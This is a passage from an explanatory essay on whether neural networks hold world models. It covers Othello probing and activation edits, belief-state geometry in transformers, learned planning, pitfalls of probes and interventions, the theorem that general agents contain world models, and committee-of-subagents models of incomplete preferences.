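To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time in the activations and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. On average they found 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed and illegal moves, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network could not have met those boards in training, so the edit was not simply switching it to a familiar game. Nanda and colleagues did as well by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer:

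new activations = old activations + α × (direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty")

where α sets the size of the push. This left 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc. Here behaviour shifts in the direction the content predicts, even when that makes the moves illegal on the real board.

The board representation also seems to be emergent. Many squares have no influence on which moves are legal next, yet the network represents them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this to two effects of training. A square that is irrelevant now may matter several moves later, so training favors computing its state early. And since the same weights process every move, computations that are useful at one point in the game also run at others.

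### Many small rules

Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the board was first completely correct with the layer at which the legal moves were. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The early papers had suggested that the network works out the board first. Cruder rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors on average. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports instead that edits succeed mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. The two studies measure success differently, and both findings would make sense if the network relied on both the board and shortcuts late in the game.

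Researchers who examined the network's internals in 2024 found that it also computes the board piecemeal. Their best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than a general procedure for following a line of discs, though they could not rule out such a procedure running alongside the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) presents an automated search for neurons that follow rules about the board.

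A network can have a world model and use heuristics to compute it, just as a person can update a mental chessboard by rules of thumb. The heuristics are therefore not proof, as some people take them to be, that the network has no world model. But they affect how far anyone can trust the model, because a patchwork of local rules can fail in positions where a general procedure would not. Under the Li, Viégas and Wattenberg criteria, if the diagram commutes only approximately, the network still has a model, which explains part of its behaviour.

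The amount and type of training also matter. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5% of the time. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite tests in which this version's outputs for the same board differed depending on how the game had reached it. They also ask whether the network trained on random games represents the rules as well as the board. Linear probes on its activations distinguish legal from illegal moves, as expected for a network trained to output legal moves. The probes also distinguish moves that are illegal because the square is occupied, because the move traps nothing, or because it is the other player's turn, which is more informative. Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether pushing the activations along these directions would change the network's moves.

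### A shape predicted in advance

In the Othello work, researchers tried one description of the board, found that it fitted badly, and then found a better one. In the belief-state experiments, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*) worked out the description first. They generated data from processes they had designed, calculated what an optimal predictor would need to track, and then looked for it in the network.

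One of their illustrations is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. It has three hidden states, depending on which item comes next. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence gives each state a probability of 1/3 and updates by the rule

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the list of probabilities, x is the symbol that just appeared, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of producing x while moving from each state to each other state. This is the same kind of filter as the swimming bacterium's. Suppose the observer sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1, so R comes next, or a random 1, so the fixed 0 comes next. The fixed 1 is twice as likely to have produced it, so the posterior is 2/3 for "R next" and 1/3 for "0 next". If another 1 follows, the first 1 must have been the fixed one and the second must have been R, so the observer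 knows that a 0 comes next.

The posterior contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. After 0 then 1, the observer is sure that R comes next. After 1 then 0, "0 next" and "1 next" are equally likely. The next symbol is a 1 with probability one half in both cases, but the probabilities of later symbols differ. A network trained only to predict the next symbol could in principle discard this difference when making that prediction, but it would lose information it needs for later ones.

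Mess3 is a process with three hidden states, so each posterior over those states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. An optimal predictor's posteriors form an intricate fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64 final activations to the posterior for each sequence. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and examined the other 80%. When they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, the regression produced only a blob at the centre of the triangle.

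In a second process, each pair of random bits is followed by their exclusive-or, and many different posteriors give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between posteriors (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

This is stronger evidence than an equally accurate probe fitted to a variable chosen afterwards, because the theory fixed in advance which point in the triangle each sequence should occupy. A researcher who tries enough codings of enough variables will eventually find one that a probe can read, and readers can't tell from the published score how many attempts failed. The theory's prediction could have been wrong, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the posteriors linearly.

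The experiment also avoids the ambiguity of the bacterium's counter, whose states fitted several sets of beliefs equally well. Shai and colleagues chose the statistics of the network's world, so they knew which beliefs would be accurate. But they did not show that the network arrives at its posteriors by Bayesian updating, or that changing a posterior would change the predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the network arrives at its posteriors. Attention is the mechanism through which a transformer combines information from earlier symbols, and the paper explains the geometry in the intermediate layers by how attention moves information around the triangle.

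Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network tracks independent processes jointly or separately. They merged the outputs of five such processes into a single stream of 432 symbols, with nothing to mark which part came from which process. Each process has a three-dimensional state, so a network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track them jointly and 5 × 2 = 10 to track them separately. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations. Early in training, networks tended to track the processes separately even when the processes were not independent and separate tracking made predictions worse.

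This is much harder with ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden process that generates it. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity forms a triangle or a similar shape. If the shape represents a mixture of possibilities, a point's position in it should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed some version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Interventions gave less convincing results, since only one of the five groups, apparently related to grammatical person, also had a high score for steering the text (0.42), and a random group reached 0.36. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses simpler input, giving Meta's language model Llama 3.2 about a hundred numbers drawn from a bell curve. The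 model converges on the right distribution. Its activations for different means and spreads lie on curved surfaces, which suggests that an edit along a straight line may push a network into states it never normally enters.

### Planning without a built-in planner

All these results concern the present state of the world. A network can predict well without having a model of what actions would do. One trained only on barometer readings and storms can forecast a storm from a falling needle, but it may be unable to predict that pushing the needle down would not cause one. Kim (2026) makes the general point in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that passive prediction does not determine what would happen under other actions without added assumptions or data from interventions. Kim also considers it a mistake to treat a successful probe as evidence of planning.

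Networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward, get data from interventions because they act and then observe the results. The best evidence of learned planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on this game without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. It solved more levels when it had extra computing steps before its first move, as one would expect if it were planning.

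In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of such a network. For each square of the level, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan that could be read before the player had moved. The plan became more accurate with each internal step. It grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a route turned out to be blocked, the network found another. When the researchers added the probes' vectors for a different route to the activations, the network usually took that route.

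Erik Jenner and colleagues found a more limited form of look-ahead in 2024 in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They switched off the program's usual search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They selected puzzles with one best line of play, in which the network makes a move, the opponent replies and the network moves again. They then replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly different position. Replacing the activations for the square where the network's second move would land impaired its choice of first move unusually badly. A simple probe could also identify that second move with 92% accuracy. Diogo Cruz later reported signs that the network handles positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line.

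Language models plan too, at least over short distances. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Features for candidate rhyme words become active at the end of the first line. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed one of the candidates, the model wrote a second line that led to a different rhyme.

The cyanobacterial clock fell short because it could not compare the results of different actions. The Sokoban network comes closest to doing so, since it abandons routes that would not work. The chess network's look-ahead is clearest in puzzles that the researchers selected for having one strong continuation, so its contribution in quieter positions is uncertain. The couplet shows a goal held in advance, but not a comparison of outcomes.

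### Misleading probes and edits

A powerful enough probe can learn to predict almost anything, so in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. To test a probe for parts of speech, for example, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe that predicts them well must be memorising them. A good probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. Probing an untrained network, as in the Othello experiments, is a similar check.

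Neither check accounts for answers already in the input. Garg re-examined a study in which probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with 0.94 to 0.98 accuracy. A simple classifier that counted strings of words in the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the scores cannot show whether the chatbot represents its users. There is stronger evidence that language models represent truth. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers classified translations from Spanish as correct or incorrect with 97% accuracy, while a classifier that used only the wording performed at chance.

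Edits can also mislead, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed with a small example in 2023. Their network has three hidden units. The first and third copy the input x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so in normal operation it equals x and comes entirely from the third unit.

Now suppose a researcher believes that the sum of the first two units represents the input. The sum tracks the input perfectly, because it equals x + 0. To make the network behave as though the input were 5 when it is really 1, the researcher raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The second unit is now 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as predicted. But the first unit has no effect on the output, and the second normally stays at 0, so the edit worked through a path that the network does not normally use.

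Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that many explanations researchers would consider correct also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. The example still suggests caution, especially when researchers search for whichever direction has the desired effect, because that search will also find dormant paths. Including a unit that is always 0 would not help a probe fitted only to read x. The Othello directions came from probes of this kind, so the successful edits were a real test.

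Many researchers explain a network by matching it to an algorithm, so that changing a variable in the algorithm corresponds to changing certain activations. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched to any network. They also perfectly matched a language model with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task the model could not perform. This is the same problem as with the rock on the beach, and the remedy is to allow only simple maps, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do.

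The restriction does not make explanations unique. Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of how each one computed a simple logical function. Many different subsets of a network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible algorithms passed the usual causal tests equally well. They suggest that uniqueness may be unnecessary if an explanation allows people to predict and control the network. That seems right for the Othello board. Uniqueness matters for a claim to have found *the* algorithm, but not for the claim that certain directions stand for discs and that edits along them change the moves accordingly.

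### Edits that launch a future

Researchers who intervene on a network usually check only its next output. Liu and Chen (2026) used a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a recurrent network, with a hidden state of 192 numbers, to predict the motion of two discs that bounce around an arena and collide. Some training examples included a sudden change in a disc's velocity and the motion that followed. They then edited the hidden state once, as though one disc had changed velocity, and let the network run for 12 steps without further input or correction. The whole predicted trajectory had to match a physical simulation with the same velocity change.

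Editing only four dimensions of the hidden state was enough. Liu and Chen worked out the procedure on three networks, then tested it unchanged on three new ones. Two of these passed fully, and the third passed when the discs collided but was not reliable enough when they did not. Random edits of the same size failed, as did edits meant for the other disc or for a different moment. Edits to the same four dimensions also worked when the researchers changed a disc's horizontal and vertical velocity together, although they had fitted the edits only to changes in one at a time. The four dimensions provide a way to change the model but are not the model itself, since after one step almost all of the edit's effect had spread to the rest of the hidden state.

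Position edits show why the controls matter. When Liu and Chen made a small edit to a disc's position, the predicted trajectory matched the simulation well enough to pass. It also passed when they made a random edit or none, so the match was not evidence that they had found the network's representation of position.

This test combines use with decouplability, because the network has to carry the altered state forward without outside input to support it. The test would be harder to run on the Othello network. A recurrent network carries everything forward in its hidden state, but a transformer processes the whole list of moves at every step, and that list would conflict with the edit. Li and colleagues found that later layers partly undid a change made in an earlier one. An experimenter would also have to alter the stored activations for all the earlier moves, then let the network play on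 and check whether every move was legal from the edited board position.

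## Inferring a model from behaviour alone

Editing a network's activations requires access to them, and companies often keep their networks private. An outsider can still give such a system tasks and watch what it does. An observer who has to guess the system's goal, as in McGregor and colleagues' theorem, seems to have little hope of inferring its beliefs, because some combination of beliefs and goals fits any deterministic behaviour. An experimenter who can set many different goals has a much better chance of working out the beliefs.

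Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its actions change its environment. They also gave a procedure for recovering that knowledge from the agent's choices.

### The general-agents theorem

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities never change, the agent always observes the current state, and it can eventually reach any state from any other.

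The simplest goals are to reach a certain state at the next step, or to reach it eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence. A goal can also include alternatives, such as either repairing a machine, or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent is just a policy, which can take into account everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate δ, also called regret, measures how far it falls short of a perfect agent. If a perfect agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It must reach at least 90% of the perfect agent's probability for every goal of depth n or less.

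Anyone who can query such a policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with a limited error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 21, and at most 0.05 at depth 201. Even an agent that fails often must have accurate knowledge if its failure rate stays the same for very deep goals. For rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability, so an imperfect agent may know almost nothing about them.

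A model in this sense includes the consequences of actions, whereas the Othello probes found only the current board state. The theorem also rules out the constant policies that satisfy the good regulator theorem, because no constant policy could achieve such varied goals.

### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose a robot stands at a gate with a button. Each press opens the gate with probability 0.7, and the robot can always come back and try again. The experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can flash its light and then see the gate open at most k times in ten presses, or sound its horn and then see the gate open more than k times in ten presses. The robot commits to one alternative when it flashes the light or sounds the horn, so that choice reveals which outcome it is betting on.

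| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Horn |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Horn |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Light |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Light |

The experimenter raises k until the robot switches from the horn to the light. With 10 presses, a perfect robot switches at 7, and the procedure estimates the probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 100 presses it would switch at 70, which gives 0.695. A robot with δ = 0.5 may pick the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. It might therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities.

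Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about how accurate the recovered probabilities should be. The procedure therefore works in practice under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

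However, these agents had been built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it is not evidence that agents develop a model when they are not built to learn one.

### Immediate goals, chance and hidden states

The theorem does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose a button and a lever open the gate equally often. A robot that pursues only the outcome of its next step does equally well with either, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. It has to pick the best action but doesn't need to estimate how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on the transition probabilities.

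Even a perfect agent with long-term goals can lack some causal knowledge. If two features of the environment always change in the same step, the agent can predict both without knowing whether one causes the other. It may then not know how one feature will respond if someone later interferes with the other.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. An agent that flips a coin for every first choice and otherwise acts perfectly succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent, but its choices reveal nothing about its world model. The extension therefore requires δ to be below ½, and its error bound is looser. For the gate, with 100 presses and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 instead of 0.05.

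Simpler goals are also enough. Cifuentes lets the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. At the gate, three openings in a row (34%) are more likely than one failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. A perfect robot picks the more likely option in both cases, so an observer can infer from its choices that the gate's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

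The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. The agent may see only unreliable signs of the current state, or none at all, but the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. So after its first choice, a perfect agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the right place often enough, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. All the information is in the first choice. Cifuentes accepts that the result may fail if speed matters. It can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, a perfect agent doesn't need to know anything about the transitions between them.

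This suggests a more general doubt about the theorem, because the goals in its proof are really questions about probabilities. If an agent answers all of them correctly, its behaviour in effect reveals those probabilities to the experimenter. A useful robot might reliably open gates, fetch tools and find engineers without being any good at goals that involve counting openings. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also suffice, but the theorem does not yet show that ordinary competence is enough.

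### Would a lookup table pass?

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with limited error, and say that an agent contains one if its policy determines such an estimate. Other researchers use the term no more strictly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls it surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

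One objection is that a lookup table would meet the theorem's conditions. Someone who knew the transition probabilities could write down the right action for every goal and every history, and a machine could act by reading from this table. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, such a machine would have no model, however well it performed.

One reply is that the full table would be too large to build. An environment with 20 states and five actions has more than 10¹⁸⁰ goals with two alternatives and a depth of three, so any real agent that handles them all must work out its answers from something much smaller. This is a good reason to expect some reuse of knowledge, though the agent could be using a patchwork of rules like those in the Othello network. And the proof uses only a small fraction of the goals. With 100 attempts per transition, it needs about 200,000 first choices in the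 same environment, and a table of those would fit easily on a phone.

The gate's row in that table would list "horn" for every k up to 69 and "light" from 70 onwards. The row does contain the number 0.7, as the point where the answer switches, but nothing else in the table depends on it. If someone moved that point to 90, the machine would answer these questions as though the gate opened 90% of the time, but it would still choose as before between waiting at the gate and taking a longer way round. An agent that planned with a single stored probability would change both choices together. The table therefore differs from a model, but finding the difference requires an intervention or a change in the world that the agent has to learn about.

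The theorem establishes a kind of tracking, because policies that are good enough must differ between environments with clearly different transition probabilities. They track a fixed rule of the environment, though, not its changing state. The theorem also supports a weak form of decouplability, because the robot must bet before it sees any of the presses, so the relevant information must already be inside it. But the lookup table can do this too, and the proof doesn't require an agent to run through possible futures. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

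If the experimenter instead assumes that the agent acts almost perfectly by the standards of its own model, the procedure can recover that model even when it is false. A robot that believed the gate opened 90% of the time would switch at 9 out of 10 presses instead of 7. But the experimenter then has to assume that the agent has a model.

### Two routes to the same corner

Behaviour can be much better evidence against a model than for one. A driver who knows the map should know the same onward routes from a corner, however they reached it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test from this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and histories that lead to different states should eventually allow different ones.

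"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full to show why checking only the next move is not enough. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A low rate of illegal moves, such as the Othello network's, is therefore weak evidence of an internal model by itself.

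Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained transformers on lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination. They trained one on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. The networks did very well on ordinary measures. Almost all their turns were legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

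| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Same treatment of two routes to the same state | Share of true differences between states found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with random changes | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Some of these scores are harsh. The test counts a continuation as allowed if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, so a turn given 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another counts as a difference. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds. The last column may underrate networks trained on shortest routes, because that training teaches them to avoid turns that are legal but wasteful.

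Detours are a fairer test, because a driver with a map can always find another way. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. Without detours, 99% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were valid. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. For the network trained on random walks, 97% of routes were still valid when half its turns were replaced.

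A probe could read the first network's location nine times out of ten, yet the network could not reliably recover from a single wrong turn. It contained the location information but did not use it as a driver would use a map. The researchers also drew the map of Manhattan implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. Even that map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone could not explain the network's map.

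Variety in training seems to matter a great deal. The Othello network trained on random games passed the same tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. Qwen 1.5 did best on that measure, at 53%. Those models are long out of date, so current ones may score differently.

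### From orbits to forces

A model should also help with new tasks. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's laws could also answer other questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trained network was more like Kepler's method or Newton's laws. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system.

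The model's predictions for the other points were poor. To find out what law it was following, the researchers trained it on forces from thousands more systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The true law is Newton's, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Each of the five samples of systems gave a different formula, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The task was possible, because a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

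In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, like words. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

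What the new networks represented depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe recovered the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The networks that received more past positions made better predictions.

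This plausibly explains the original failure, but it relies on probes, and Liu and colleagues did not report whether their network could learn to predict forces from a few examples. An ellipse is a good model of an orbit, so a network that has learned ellipses and not forces still has a model, though not the one the experimenters were testing for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs someone to propose a model first, so a failure rules out only the proposed model.

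Their results on Othello are similarly mixed. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 labelled positions and examined their predictions for other positions. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating different routes to the same board alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. But predicting random labels is a strange task, since someone who knew the board well might reasonably expect similar boards to have similar labels. When the task was to identify which colour had more discs, earlier training on Othello raised accuracy from 75% to 96%, so the network had learned something about the board that it could reuse.

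The researchers also ran a small version of the orbit test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the models had to write out hundreds of predictions. Newer models have replaced all three, so this result is little evidence of what current models can do.

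### Could the procedure work on a bacterium?

The extraction procedure as it stands cannot be run on *E. coli*, because the cell's policy does not take a goal as an input. An experimenter cannot tell the cell to aim for at most seven rises in sugar out of ten. An experimenter could change what the cell needs, for example by starving it of phosphate, but this would provide only a few simple goals, not the long sequences that the theorem requires.

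An experimenter could instead vary the bet by evolving populations in environments where making an unneeded digestive enzyme reduces fitness by different amounts. The amount of evidence each population needed before making the enzyme would reveal something about its beliefs. But each population would be a different agent, perhaps with a different model, and the theorem requires one policy that can pursue many goals. The cell also violates other assumptions of the theorem, since it may look only one step ahead, it senses concentrations rather than its true position, and it can die, so it cannot always go back and try again.

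The equivalent-histories test is much more promising, because it needs no goal. The cell from the earlier examples registers a rise 60% of the time when swimming up and 40% when swimming down. If it only counts rises and falls, a rise followed by a fall should leave it in the same state as a fall followed by a rise. If it also allows for a 10% chance of reversal between readings, the later reading should count for more, so the cell's probability of "up" should be 48% after a rise then a fall, and 52% after a fall then a rise.

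An experimenter could deliver both sequences to cells held in place and compare how often their motors switch to tumbling over the next few seconds. The difference would be small, so the test would need many cells or longer sequences chosen to make the two predictions differ more. It would also need pairs of sequences that should have the same effect if the cell uses the filter. A cell that did not respond to the sugar at all would also respond the same way to both sequences in such a pair, so the evidence for a filter would have to come from both kinds of pair.

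## Committees of subagents as a description of preferences

Choices can reveal what a system wants as well as what it believes, but sometimes no single utility function fits those choices. In 2019 Wentworth argued that many such systems still choose exactly as a committee of subagents would, in which each member maximises its own utility function. The mathematics is sound, but it describes only behaviour, and a system can behave like a committee without having any parts that are agents.

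### A missing preference

Wentworth's example is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. They won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Their preferences are incomplete because they do not rank these two pizzas. Nobody can exploit them by charging a small fee for each swap in a series that returns them to their original pizza, because they would never accept every swap in such a series.

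This is easy to confuse with indifference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the two by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. Refusing to swap in either direction is not enough to establish a gap, since an indifferent person might also refuse, to avoid the bother.

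### From a graph to a committee

To build the committee, draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza the eater would accept in exchange. The arrows never form a loop, so it is possible to list the pizzas in an order in which every arrow points forward. There are two such lists:

- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both
- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both

Each list on its own adds a preference that the eater doesn't have. But if each list is one committee member's ranking, from worst to best, and the committee accepts a swap only if no member loses by it, the committee makes the same choices as the eater. Both members agree to give up cheese for anything else, and to give up either single topping for both toppings. One member vetoes the swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the other vetoes the reverse.

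The method works for any finite set of options, provided the preferences contain no loops. It needs enough lists for every unranked pair to appear in both orders. The smallest number of members that meets this requirement is called the order dimension of the preferences. For the pizzas it is two, because a single member would either favour one of the toppings or, if it rated them equally, accept swaps in both directions.

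If an eater accepts a swap only when the new pizza keeps all the old toppings and adds more, the committee needs one member per topping, so ten members cover all 1,024 combinations of ten toppings. Other preferences can require far more members. In the worst cases, the number of members grows in proportion to the number of options, and the committee is then no simpler than a table of all the choices.

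### Hidden states and markets

Wentworth became interested in missing preferences because of systems whose choices depend on their past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No ranking of cities fits these choices. We can fix this by treating "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as separate states, and splitting Boston the same way. The traveller can never exchange one version of New York for the other, so there is no preference between them, and a committee can represent the preferences that remain.

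In a market, the hidden state is who owns what. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, illustrates this with two traders in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice and Bob trade peppers (p) and mushrooms (m), and their utilities, with logarithms to base 10, are:

Alice: log p + ½ log m

Bob: ½ log p + log m

Suppose the market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, nearly all owned by one trader, and an outsider offers 20 peppers for 15 mushrooms.

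| Who owns nearly everything | Owner's utility before | Owner's utility after | Market's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3.00 | 3.04 | Accepts |
| Bob | 3.00 | 2.97 | Refuses |

The totals and the offer are the same in both cases, but the answers differ, so no utility function over the market's total holdings can give both.

Soares replied that one should consider the market's preferences over who gets which goods rather than over the totals. Wentworth answered that those preferences would still have gaps. Suppose one offer takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both and Alice had then given Bob a pepper, each would have gained one pepper. Soares argued that sufficiently clever traders would find a way to make this gain.

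### Committees that sign contracts

This argument changed Wentworth's mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee with incomplete preferences can often do better by agreeing in advance to complete them. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
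| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose they have mushroom, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy and then to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they are left with mushroom. If John had promised to allow the first swap and David the second, they would have ended up with pepperoni, and each would have gained 1. The contract gives the committee a complete ranking, with anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni.

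A simple exchange of promises fails if one kind of offer is much more common. Suppose that over 100 evenings John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 and anchovy for pepperoni on 60. If both give up their vetoes, John gains 100 but David loses 20, so David should not sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, then on average the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, so both men expect to gain 20.

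They extend the argument to any system that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. This is another form of Thornley's test, where B is the slightly improved version of A. If no such trio exists, one can give unranked options the same utility without contradicting any preference, so the system is in practice already a utility maximiser. The original four pizzas contain no such trio, because the only missing preference is between mushroom and pepperoni. The 2019 example was therefore too simple to show that a committee is needed.

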